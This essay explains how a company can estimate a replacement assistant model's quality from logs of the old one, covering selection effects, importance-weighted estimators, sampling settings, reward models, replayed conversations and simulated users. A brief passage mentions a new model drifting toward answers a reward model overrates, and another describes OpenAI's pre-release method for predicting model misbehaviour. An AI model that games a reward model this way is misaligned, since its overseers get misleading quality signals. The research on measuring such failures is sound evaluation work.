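Researchers who recruit participants and follow them lose some too. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 28 of 183 participants dropped out within three weeks, and the main analysis covered the 155 who finished. About 12 dropouts came from the chatbot group and 16 from the control group, and these similar losses make a comparison between the groups more credible. An average over everyone who started would be less certain. If 70% of those who finished such a study were satisfied, the share among all who started could be anywhere from 59%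 to 75%.

### Asking people who have left

The company can also contact former users. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 108 of the 439 people who completed a follow-up survey had stopped using Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. Those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, so a log of current users would overrepresent heavy users. Staying wasn't clearly a good sign, because sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being.

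The survey covers only the 108 former users who answered, so it has a selection effect of its own. As with rating requests, a company could reduce this effect by choosing inactive accounts at random and following up with those who don't reply. Asking former users what they last wanted help with and how they do that task now would help distinguish people who moved to a competitor from those who went back to doing the work themselves.

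Even a large survey of current users misses the people who have left. In June, Anthropic (2026) linked about 9,700 survey responses to usage data, after dropping anyone with fewer than five sessions over a few weeks. People who handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about what AI would do for their pay and job prospects. Anthropic considered whether these people were just more enthusiastic about AI, and found that adjusting for how long they had used Claude barely changed the result.

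But users who signed up long ago and are still active are also the ones who stayed. Someone who handed over whole tasks, got poor results and quit would be missing from the survey no matter how early they had joined. Anthropic's five-session cut-off, chosen to reduce noise, would also exclude people who had nearly stopped using the assistant. A short survey of those infrequent users would show whether they were less optimistic.

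### Testing on tasks from outside the log

If people have stopped bringing a task, the company has to look for it outside its conversation logs. One source is O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, which Anthropic already uses to classify conversations. By February 2026, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs. When a task is missing, the company can't tell from the log whether nobody tried it, people tried it and failed, or they do it on a business account. The company could draw several hundred tasks at random from the database, have the model attempt them and pay people in those occupations to judge the results.

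This would be expensive, and the tasks would need weights, since people do some tasks on the list every day and others once a year. A short description of a task also lacks the documents and background that a real user would supply. Without a user to correct mistakes along the way, the assistant might look worse in the test than it is in practice.

A cheaper option is to keep a random sample of prompts from each cohort's first month and run every new model on them. In the spreadsheet example, this sample would show the improvement from 66% to 82% even if nobody had asked about spreadsheets for a year. The company would still need reviewers to judge the answers, and it couldn't keep prompts that users had deleted. The sample would also miss tasks that people never brought because they had heard that the assistant couldn't do them.

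## Learning about another model from answers sampled with little variety

A company replacing its assistant's model wants to know how users will rate the new model's answers. It can run the new model on stored prompts, but users have rated only the old model's answers. The company can weight those ratings to estimate how users would rate the new model, but only if the old model had some chance of giving the same answers. That chance depends largely on how the product samples answers.

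### Temperature, truncation and greedy decoding

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the product's settings determine how the model picks one. Suppose a user asks where to spend a weekend in France, and the candidates for the next word are Lyon (60%), Lille (30%) and Nantes (10%).

The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice of word is. The product raises each word's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one, so a low temperature makes the most likely word even more likely. Truncated sampling drops unlikely words. A common version, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word.

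| Setting | Lyon | Lille | Nantes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes Nantes rare, but truncation rules it out. When truncation drops a word, every answer containing that word has zero probability, so the overlap condition fails.

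A long answer from a new model almost always contains at least one token that the old model's truncation would have dropped. Suppose the new model writes answers of 300 tokens and has a 1% chance of picking such a token at each step. Then only $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, of its answers could have come from the old model.

### Many wordings of one recommendation

Most of that lost overlap may not matter, because a user who wants a weekend trip probably cares whether the assistant suggests Lyon or Nantes, not whether it writes "lovely" or "charming". But a model may word its answer in millions of ways and recommend Lyon every time. The log then contains many different texts, each with a tiny probability, and no information about how users would react to Nantes.

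Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar a model's answers to the same prompt are. They took 100 open-ended requests from WildChat, such as a request for a motto, and had each model answer each request 50 times at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They compared embeddings of the answers on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers was above 0.8, while answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

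They also tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which drops words whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most likely word's. Even then, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82.

These scores are hard to interpret because two answers to one prompt share a subject and a format even if they recommend different things. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that between 20% and 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity. But the score alone doesn't show how much of the rest is in the content.

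Schaeffer and colleagues then measured the content of answers. They asked 15 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and the next most common image, a sculptor, in 18.4%. Some answers offered several metaphors, but of the 617 that gave only one, 85% used a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so answers to other prompts may vary more. But the figures pool 15 models, and the answers that listed several metaphors came mainly from five of them, so a single assistant's log could be more uniform than the pooled figures suggest.

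Changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of answers, as measured by embeddings. Models can therefore give other answers but seldom do so by default.

A company can measure how often its old model makes each recommendation without involving users. It can run the model many times on a stored prompt and have a classifier label what each answer recommends. Fifty runs would miss a recommendation with a 1% chance about 60% of the time, so the company may need thousands, but these take only computing time. The same runs on the new model would show where the two differ. The old ratings are still relevant where both models recommend Lyon, but where the new model recommends Nantes more often, the company needs ratings that the log may not have.

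### How many ratings a rare recommendation gets

Suppose 100,000 users ask for a weekend trip suggestion and 2% of them rate the answer. If the old model recommends Nantes in 1% of its answers, 1,000 users see that recommendation and 20 rate it. If it recommends Nantes in 0.01% of its answers, ten users see it, and the expected number of ratings is 0.2. There is then an 82% chance that the log contains no rating of Nantes.

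A moderate change in temperature can make this difference. If one word decides the recommendation, and at a temperature of 1 that word has a 90% chance of being Lyon and a 10% chance of being Nantes, the chance of Nantes falls to about 1.2% at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.015% at 0.25.

Even 20 ratings of Nantes give only a rough estimate of its approval. If 12 are favourable, the estimate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 points. Suppose that 80% of the 1,980 ratings for Lyon are favourable, and that a new model would recommend each town half the time. Its estimated approval is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%, give or take 11 points. If the new model recommended Nantes only 5% of the time, the estimate would be 79%, give or take about 2 points. The log therefore allows much more precise estimates for small changes in what the assistant recommends than for large ones.

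These margins also assume that people who rate a Nantes answer are typical of those who see one, which the log can't confirm.

### How many samples a long answer needs

The calculation above treats all answers that recommend Nantes as the same. If the company instead weights each answer by the probability of its exact text, as inverse propensity weighting strictly requires, small differences between the models multiply over the length of the answer.

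The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the weight is $\rho(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$, where $\mu$ is the old model and $\pi$ the new one. The divergence is the average logarithm of this weight over the answers that the new model would write:

$$L = D(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \rho(y)\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A difference of 0.05 nats per token is small. The new model typically gives the token it picks about a 5% higher probability than the old model does. But over 300 tokens the difference adds up to 15 nats, so a typical answer from the new model is $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, times less likely to come from the old model than from the new one.

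Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that a weighted estimate needs a sample of roughly $e^L$ records if $\log \rho$ usually stays close to its average. Importance sampling is the general name for estimating an average under one distribution from samples drawn from another. Let $I$ be the true average of some reaction $f$ under the new model, $I_n$ the weighted estimate from $n$ records and $Y$ an answer drawn from the new model. If $n = e^{L+t}$ for some $t \geq 0$, then

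$$\mathbb{E}\,|I_n - I| \le \|f\| \left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P\left(\log \rho(Y) > L + t/2\right)}\right)$$

where $\|f\|$ is the root mean square of the reaction, at most 1 for a thumbs rating coded as 0 or 1. The error becomes small once $t$ is large enough to cover the usual spread of $\log \rho$. The theorem also has a converse, for samples of only $e^{L-t}$ records. If every user likes every answer, the estimate should be 1, but with too few records it will probably be well below that.

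| Length of answer | Divergence at 0.05 nats per token | $e^L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens | 1.5 nats | 4 |
| 100 tokens | 5 nats | 150 |
| 300 tokens | 15 nats | 3.3 million |
| 600 tokens | 30 nats | 11 trillion |

These are numbers of rated answers, so at a rating rate of 2%, 3.3 million ratings require about 160 million conversations. If truncation gives some of the new model's answers zero probability under the old model, the divergence is infinite and no sample is large enough.

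Even 3.3 million ratings is an optimistic estimate for answers of 300 tokens. The earlier theorem leaves a range around $e^L$ undecided, and Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) give an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. As the problem grows, the estimate converges to the truth if and only if the weight of a typical answer from the new model becomes negligible compared with $n$. If $\log \rho$ is roughly normally distributed with an average of 15, its standard deviation must be about 5.5. Half of the new model's answers then have weights above 3.3 million, so a log of 3.3 million ratings represents only about half of the new model's answers. To represent 97.5% of them, the company would need roughly 150 billion ratings.

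With 2,000 ratings, the weighted estimate would usually put satisfaction below 10%, even if every user was satisfied.

The company may not notice the problem from the estimated margin of error. In an example whose true value they knew, Chatterjee and Diaconis found that the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even though the estimate was inaccurate. Records with very large weights are rare, and until one appears in the log, the weights show no sign of the problem.

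They propose instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only if this average is below a threshold such as 1%. This works in many cases, but they also describe one where it fails. Suppose the old model recommends Nantes once in a million answers and the new one half the time. A log of 10,000 answers almost certainly contains only Lyon, each answer has a weight of about 0.5, and the largest weight is a negligible share of the total. But the average weight is about 0.5 when it should be 1, which shows that about half of what the new model would say is missing from the log. The company should check this average before rescaling the weights to add up to one, as analysts often do, because rescaling hides the shortfall.

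### Learning from a translator's single best output

The extreme form of this problem arose in machine translation before it arose in chat assistants. Commercial translation systems usually show only their most probable translation, so their logs contain no alternatives. In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) studied whether a company could still improve a translation system from such a log. They wanted to find settings that produce better translations, which can be easier than estimating how good another system is.

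With random sampling, the system would maximise the weighted average reward. When the old system always shows its best output, each logged translation has a propensity of 1, so the weights disappear and the objective becomes

$$\hat R(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\, \pi(y_t \mid x_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, between 0 and 1, that the old translation $y_t$ of sentence $x_t$ received. Lawrence and colleagues write an equivalent formula with losses to be minimised.

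This objective has a degenerate solution. Suppose the log holds two sentences, whose translations received rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the new system assigns to those translations, the objective is $(0.9\,p_1 + 0.1\,p_2)/2$. It is largest when both probabilities are 1, as it would be for any positive rewards, so the system learns to reproduce the bad translation as faithfully as the good one.

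Lawrence and colleagues fix this with two control variates, which are extra quantities that make an estimate more stable. They divide the objective by one of these, the average probability that the new system assigns to the logged translations. In the example, this gives $(0.9\,p_1 + 0.1\,p_2)/(p_1 + p_2)$. A system that reproduces both translations now scores 0.5, and one that avoids the bad translation scores up to 0.9.

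But the system can now reach the maximum by reproducing only the best-rewarded translations and avoiding all the others, without learning what to write instead. The other control variate therefore brings in a reward model, trained on the log, that predicts a reward $\hat r(x, y)$ for every candidate translation. The full objective is

$$\hat R(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[(r_t - c\,\hat r_t)\,\bar\pi(y_t \mid x_t) + c\sum_{y}\hat r(x_t, y)\,\pi(y \mid x_t)\right]$$

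where $\bar\pi$ is the rescaled probability, $\hat r_t$ the predicted reward for the logged translation and $c$ a number chosen to reduce variance. The last term rewards the system for moving towards translations that the log doesn't contain but that the model expects to be good.

These objectives were tested on two systems, one translating TED talks from German into English and the other translating news commentary from French into English. Both had been trained on other kinds of text. The figures are BLEU scores on test sentences.

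| | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 22.8 | 25.3 |
| Rescaled probabilities only | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| With the reward model, $c = 1$ | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| With the reward model, tuned $c$ | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| System tuned on human translations | +2.8 | +2.8 |

On the TED talks, the best version closed most of the gap to a system trained on human translations. The gains were about the same in a parallel experiment where the old system sampled its translations at random, and Lawrence and colleagues conclude that deterministic logging is acceptable.

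However, the researchers simulated user ratings by comparing each logged translation with a human one, using a sentence-level version of BLEU. Every translation therefore got a rating, no rating was careless, and the ratings measured nearly the same thing as the final test. In the eBay study, the real star ratings were no better for training than random ones.

Lawrence and colleagues also tried to estimate how good a system was, using 10,000 sentences that the old system had translated with random sampling. Depending on the method and the text, the estimates were off by an average of 1 to 8 BLEU points. In most cases, the error was larger than the 2.8-point gap between the starting system and the one tuned on human translations. So a company may be able to improve a system with a log that is too poor to measure the improvement.

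### Whether varied questions replace varied answers

Lawrence and colleagues conjecture that their method works without randomised outputs because the inputs vary. The system may translate a word differently in different sentences, depending on the neighbouring words, so the log as a whole includes many phrase translations. They cite a similar observation about online adverts, where the variety of users and pages created enough variety in the adverts shown.

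The experiments are consistent with this but don't test it, because they didn't check whether the gains shrink when the inputs are less varied. The translation systems were also simple, with only 12 or 14 adjustable weights, such as how much the language model's score counts. Thousands of varied sentences contain plenty of information for setting a dozen weights, but they may not contain enough to adjust a chat model with billions of parameters.

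An assistant's answers also vary with its users. Suppose that an assistant with greedy decoding gets questions about back pain. It recommends stretching to everyone who mentions a desk job, and 80% of them are satisfied. It recommends walking to everyone else, and 60% of them are satisfied. The log doesn't show how many desk workers would be satisfied with a new model that recommends walking to everyone. The figure would be 60% if satisfaction depends only on the advice, but 80% if desk workers are just easier to please.

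Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, offer a way to separate these explanations when a system chooses by a fixed rule. They compare people just on either side of the boundary where the rule's choice changes. In the back-pain example, some users write that they "sit a lot" or "work from home", and small differences in wording change whether the model recommends stretching or walking. If 76% of the users just on the stretching side are satisfied, and 72% of those just on the walking side, then the advice probably accounts for about 4 points of the 20-point difference. Estimated satisfaction among desk workers who are told to walk would be 80 − 4 = 76%.

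The method assumes that people just on either side of the boundary would react similarly to the same advice. To draw conclusions about people far from it, Narita and colleagues also assume that the difference between two choices is the same for everyone. If stretching helps desk workers much more than other people, the 4 points apply only near the boundary. The result is still useful if the new model moves the boundary only slightly.

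Narita and colleagues applied the method to coupons at Mercari, an online marketplace, and predicted that giving coupons to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost. But a coupon policy has few options, and a short list of numbers describes each customer. For an assistant, the company would first have to sort answers into a few types and decide which prompts count as neighbours. It could find the boundary by running the old model on slightly reworded prompts.

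Answers from successive models can also supply variety. If last spring's model recommended walking to desk workers, the company has ratings of that advice. To use those ratings, the company must assume that the users, their questions and their rating habits haven't changed since then.

### Grouping similar answers

If two models rarely produce exactly the same text, the company can compare groups of similar texts instead. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for this. In its setting, a system adds one of many hidden instructions to a user's request, a language model writes a sentence, and the user clicks or doesn't. The goal is to learn which instruction to use for which user.

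Ordinary weighting treats every instruction as unrelated to the others. Their method looks at the sentences that result. It replaces the probability of an instruction with the probability of producing a sentence in the neighbourhood $\phi(s)$ of the one that the user saw:

$$w = \frac{\pi(\phi(s) \mid x)}{\mu(\phi(s) \mid x)}$$

The old system therefore needs only to have had some chance of producing something similar to each sentence that the new system might show. It doesn't need to have tried every instruction or produced every sentence. Kiyohara and colleagues call this condition similar sentence support.

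A larger neighbourhood makes overlap more likely and the weights smaller, so the estimate varies less. But it also groups together sentences that users would judge differently, which biases the estimate.

In a test with 1,000 candidate instructions and 50,000 records, the system wrote personalised film descriptions. The method's average improvement over using no instruction was five times that of other methods. The old system picked instructions at random, with better ones more likely, and a model trained on film ratings simulated the users' reactions. The test therefore shows that the method uses a randomised log efficiently, but not that similar sentences get similar reactions from real people.

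That assumption seems risky for an assistant. "Take the tablets with food" and "Don't take the tablets with food" are similar sentences, but a user should react very differently to them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that up to a third of answers with different ideas scored above 0.8, which suggests that a neighbourhood based on embeddings can easily group such answers together. Kiyohara and colleagues used a different embedding model, so the 0.8 threshold doesn't apply exactly to their work.

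Sorting answers by what they recommend avoids some of this. In the weekend-trip example, if the old model suggests Nantes in 1% of answers and the new one in 5%, each rating of a Nantes answer gets a weight of 5, however long the answers are. But the company then assumes that only the recommendation matters, so if the new model recommends the same towns but explains them better, the estimate will show no improvement.

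### Preferences among a few candidate answers

Another approach limits the number of possible answers. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) consider logs in which a model offers several answers to a prompt and a person ranks them. They want to predict how often another model's first choice would be the one people prefer. They assume that each prompt has a fixed list of candidate answers, and they rescale each model's probabilities to add up to one over that list. This avoids the tiny propensities of long texts.

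Their improved estimator ignores the order in which the old model listed its answers and bases the weights only on the set of answers shown. If a person ranked every candidate on the list, both models would have shown the same set, and all the weights would be 1. The estimator assumes that order doesn't affect people's preferences, which can fail, as in the earlier example of users who click whichever answer is on the left.

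Bhargava and colleagues tested this on 500 prompts with seven answers each, written by various models. They used a small model, Phi-3, as the old model and gradually shifted the new model towards another, Llama-3. Weighting by sets gave the best estimates when people saw more than two answers at a time, and ordinary weighting gave the worst in every case. With two answers, a reward model did well, but mainly because people liked the best two answers about equally, so it was hard to do better than always guessing 50%.

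An assistant's log usually has one or two answers per prompt, and the new model can write an answer that isn't in the log. The estimate then covers only how the new model would choose among the logged answers. To use the method on its own product, a company would have to collect several answers to each prompt and have people rank them.

### Predicting the missing ratings

A company can also do without the weights by training a reward model on the log, having the new model answer stored prompts and averaging the predicted ratings. This produces a number even when the old model had no chance of giving the new answers.

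The estimate is only as accurate as the reward model's predictions for answers that nobody rated. Narita and colleagues warn that such predictions may be badly biased when the log contains each choice for only a limited range of people. In Bhargava and colleagues' simulations, the reward model's estimates became worse than weighted ones when the researchers added enough noise to the features the model used.

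A reward model can also look accurate on average but predict individual cases poorly. In Lawrence and colleagues' translation log, the average predicted reward for the TED talks was within 0.7 BLEU points of the true average, but the typical error for a single sentence was 15 points. The errors cancelled out over a random sample of the same log, but they may not do so over a new model's answers, especially if training pushed that model towards answers the reward model overrates.

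Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches by starting from the reward model's prediction and using weighted ratings to correct its errors. If the old model had some chance of giving every answer, the estimate is right on average as long as either the reward model or the propensities are right. Bhargava and colleagues found that noise in the reward model's features affected these estimators less than it affected the reward model alone.

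But the correction uses only the ratings in the log. Suppose the log contains 2,000 ratings of Lyon, 80% of them favourable, and none of Nantes. The reward model has learned that users like friendly answers about French towns, so it predicts 80% approval for Nantes too. The weighted correction fixes errors about Lyon but leaves the prediction for Nantes unchanged. If users would approve of Nantes only 40% of the time, the estimate for a new model that always recommends Nantes would be twice its true approval rate.

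Testing the reward model on ratings held back from training wouldn't reveal the error, because those ratings are all about Lyon too. The company would have to pay reviewers to judge some Nantes answers, or deliberately show a few to users.

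## Users who change how they ask as the model changes

The methods in the previous section treat the user's prompt as fixed when estimating how a new model would answer it. But after a few weeks with an assistant, people know which wordings work, which answers they can trust and which they need to check. The prompts and ratings in a log therefore depend partly on the model that was running when users wrote them.

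### From yesterday's answer to today's rating

The influence runs in two steps:

1. Yesterday's answer → what the user expects of the assistant
2. What the user expects → how the user words today's prompt, and how carefully the user checks today's answer → today's rating

Suppose an old model ignored the last pages of a long contract that a user asked it to summarise, so the user now pastes in contracts one section at a time. A new model could summarise the whole contract, but the log contains only short sections, which both models summarise well, so the new model looks no better than the old one.

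Expectations also affect the ratings. Suppose users ask for 1,000 references a month, and the old model gets 200 of them wrong. The users have learned to check, so they catch 160 errors and click thumbs-down each time. A new model gets only 100 wrong. In its first month, users still check as carefully as before and catch 80. Half a year later the model is the same, but users trust it more, check less and catch 30. Complaints have fallen by more than 80% since the old model, although errors have only halved.

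### Separating the model from the prompts

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured how much adaptation matters for image generators. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts, and randomly gave each person OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting the prompts. Participants didn't know which model they had. Each wrote at least ten prompts, and the top fifth earned a bonus.

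People with DALL-E 3 produced images that were closer to the target by 0.0164 on a similarity scale, or 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To find out how much the prompts had contributed, the researchers ran the prompts from both groups on both models. Let $Q(m, p)$ be the average similarity when model $m$ receives prompts that people wrote while using model $p$. Then

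$$\underbrace{Q(3,3) - Q(2,2)}_{0.0164} = \underbrace{Q(3,2) - Q(2,2)}_{0.0084} + \underbrace{Q(3,3) - Q(3,2)}_{0.0079}$$

apart from rounding. The better model accounted for 51% of the gain and the better prompts for nearly all the rest. The prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 3 made no detectable difference on DALL-E 2, so they helped only because the newer model could use the extra detail.

A company that runs last year's prompts on its new model measures only the 0.0084 improvement. In this experiment, it would have missed about half of the total improvement. That estimate is rough, because the p-value of 0.024 for the prompting effect implies a margin of error of around 0.007. The prompts' share could be anywhere from under a tenth to nearly nine tenths.

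The company might try to fix this by rewriting the old prompts to suit the new model. In the experiment, GPT-4's rewriting erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3, because it often added details or changed the prompt's meaning.

The task also made adaptation unusually easy. Participants could see the target, compare each attempt with it and try again immediately, and they could earn money by doing well. Someone who asks a chat assistant for legal advice has no target to compare the answer with.

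### How much users of text assistants adapt

Studies of chat logs suggest that people form habits quickly and then change them slowly. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 WildChat sessions and found that users' phrasing settled within three to five sessions. Among 246 GPT-3.5 users who tried GPT-4 when it became available, phrasing became more varied again after the switch, about as varied as a typical newcomer's. This fits the idea that a new model prompts people to experiment, but the users chose when to switch, and some may have done so because they had a new kind of task, which could also have changed their wording.

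In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot during six months of 2024. Individual users' messages became 6–10% more complex over time, and their share of completed tasks rose by at most 2%. Changes across all users were about three times as large, mainly because newcomers wrote differently from earlier users. The complexity figures are more reliable than the completion figures, because the language model that judged whether tasks were complete often disagreed with human annotators. The study didn't compare users before and after a particular model change, so it doesn't contradict the image experiment, but it suggests that ordinary users adapt less than people who get ten paid attempts at one task.

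Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Explicit statements of what the user wanted done became 14.9 percentage points less common. They suggest that users have learned to rely on the model to work out the request. But different people may have written the two sets, so newcomers could explain some of the change. Old prompts can therefore misrepresent future ones even if no existing user changes how they ask.

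In the image experiment, a better model led people to write more detailed prompts, while ChatGPT users came to spell out less. So a company can't assume that users of a better model will write longer prompts, or shorter ones.

### Replaying a whole conversation

The problem gets worse when a company replays a whole conversation, sending the recorded user messages to a new model one after another. Every message after the first is a reply to something the old model wrote.

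Suppose a user asks for a packing list for a week in Norway. The old model lists 60 items, so the user asks it to cut the list to 15. The shorter list leaves out a rain jacket, and the user points this out in a third message. The old model apologises and adds one.

The company now replays these three messages to a new model. Its first answer is everything the user wanted, a list of 15 items that includes a rain jacket. A real user would probably have left at that point, but the user in the replay still asks for a cut to 15 items and then complains that the rain jacket is missing. If the new model apologises, reviewers may mark it down for accepting a false complaint. If it says that the jacket is already on the list, the conversation looks odd.

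Replay can also make the new model look better than it is. Suppose the new model's list leaves out the plug adapter, which the old list included. The recorded user never complains about the missing adapter, but a real user might have.

Longer conversations are harder to replay. If each new answer has a 20% chance of making the next recorded message unsuitable, 64% of three-message conversations still make sense at the end, but only 13% of ten-message ones do.

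The mismatch can be mild when user messages depend little on the answers. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), researchers wrote the user's side in advance, then had a language model check 750 of these messages against the replies they followed. After a manual review, 55 counted as slightly off, and none of the mismatches seemed serious enough to affect the conversation. Real users react more to the replies they get. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports that users of AI agents that can use tools explicitly pointed out errors in 38.7% of sessions with more than one user message.

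Replaying users' messages can distort test results even when it barely changes the average pass rate. On 200 matched test cases in *TurnFlow* (2026), models passed 35.0% with replayed user messages and 36.5% with a simulated user who responded to the model. But testing a model on messages from another model's conversations had large effects in both directions. A company runs this kind of test when it replays its old model's log to a new model.

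Discarding recorded conversations whose later messages don't fit a new model's answers creates a new selection effect. The developers of the language model *Jais 3* (2026) replayed recorded conversations to add reasoning to the answers in their training data. They rejected any new answer that disagreed with the original, because later messages built on the original. This makes sense for training data, but a company that compared two models this way would keep only the cases where they agreed.

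### Partial remedies for the replay problem

| Method | Who replies to the new model | What it still misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring only the next answer | Nobody | How the conversation would have continued | Judging the answers |
| Simulated users | A language model | How real users differ from simulated ones | Checking the simulation against people |
| Live trial | Real users | What users learn after the trial ends | Showing users a less proven model |

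In the Norway example, a company that scores only the first answer would give the new model credit for its good list. The company could also show the new model the conversation up to the user's second message, including the old model's list of 60 items, and score its next reply. That would test how well the new model repairs the old model's answer, which the new model's own users might never need it to do. In both cases, the prompt comes from someone used to the old model.

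OpenAI predicts how often a new model will misbehave by having it write the next answer in conversations with an earlier model, each cut off at a chosen point. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A post about it, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, describes a check on GPT-5.4 that covered types of bad behaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time.

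This is good evidence that the next answer is enough for some purposes. But a reviewer or a classifier can recognise misbehaviour in a single answer, whereas a user's satisfaction may depend on the whole conversation. The method also got the direction right for large changes, which doesn't show that it could detect a difference of two or three points in satisfaction.

A company can simulate users by keeping the real first message and having a language model write the later ones to fit the new model's answers. Simulated users tend to be too easy to please. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with those of seven simulators working on the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The six simulators built by prompting general-purpose models averaged between 309 and 2,102 words, and the one trained on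 real users' messages averaged 90. Simulated users generally revealed more about themselves and gave more positive feedback, which made the assistant's job easier.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. Those tested as judges often gave higher ratings than people did.

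A company that compares two models using simulators can pick the wrong one if the simulators overstate one model's success more than the other's. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulators understated an assistant's success on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. They were also least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A new model that mainly improves on hard tasks, or helps these speakers, could therefore score worse than the old model with simulators even if it does better with people.

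Simulated users also lack months of experience with the old model, unless the company finds a way to add it. They can therefore fix the mismatched replies within a conversation but still not show how long-standing users would react to the change.

### Assistants that remember their users

Memory features also let past interactions affect today's log. If the assistant stores facts about a user or searches earlier conversations, two people who type the same prompt may effectively be using different assistants.

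For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users paste identical questions into their own accounts, and also sent the questions directly to the same models without any user's history. For a question asking for five company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of the direct answers but only 35% of those from users' accounts. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to personalisation, although the chat products may also have added their own instructions or settings.

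A company that reruns its old model to estimate propensities, as the previous section suggested, should therefore include each user's stored memories as they were at the time. Otherwise it may conclude that the old model almost always recommended Tesla and underestimate the variety in its log. But the variety that memories add isn't random, since users who were recommended other companies also had different histories.

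Different answers don't necessarily lead to different ratings. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which some participants were randomly assigned a model that could see their earlier chats. This access had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model.

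### When users haven't yet learned a better model

A live trial solves the replay problem because real users respond to the new model's own answers. But they bring habits from the old model, so a short trial may understate what the new model can do for them.

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, and protests led it to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines posts in which users describe learning GPT-4o's quirks and building elaborate prompts around them, then losing the benefit of that work when the model was replaced.

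Some of this dissatisfaction would probably fade as people learned to use GPT-5. But users also called it less creative and less reliable, and some missed a companion. Practice wouldn't necessarily fix these problems. The posts also come from people who cared enough to write them.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) provides a rough check on early reactions. On Reddit, changes in opinion during about the first nine days after GPT-5's release correlated at 0.78 with the changes over a longer period. The longer period appears to include those nine days, which would make some of this correlation automatic. The correlation also doesn't show how much individual users changed their minds.

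### When users haven't yet tired of a pleasing one

Short trials can also make a model look too good. Kirk and colleagues gave 2,028 British adults versions of the same model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager to form a relationship. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. Ratings of helpfulness differed little between the versions and stayed steady, so they would have misled a company less.

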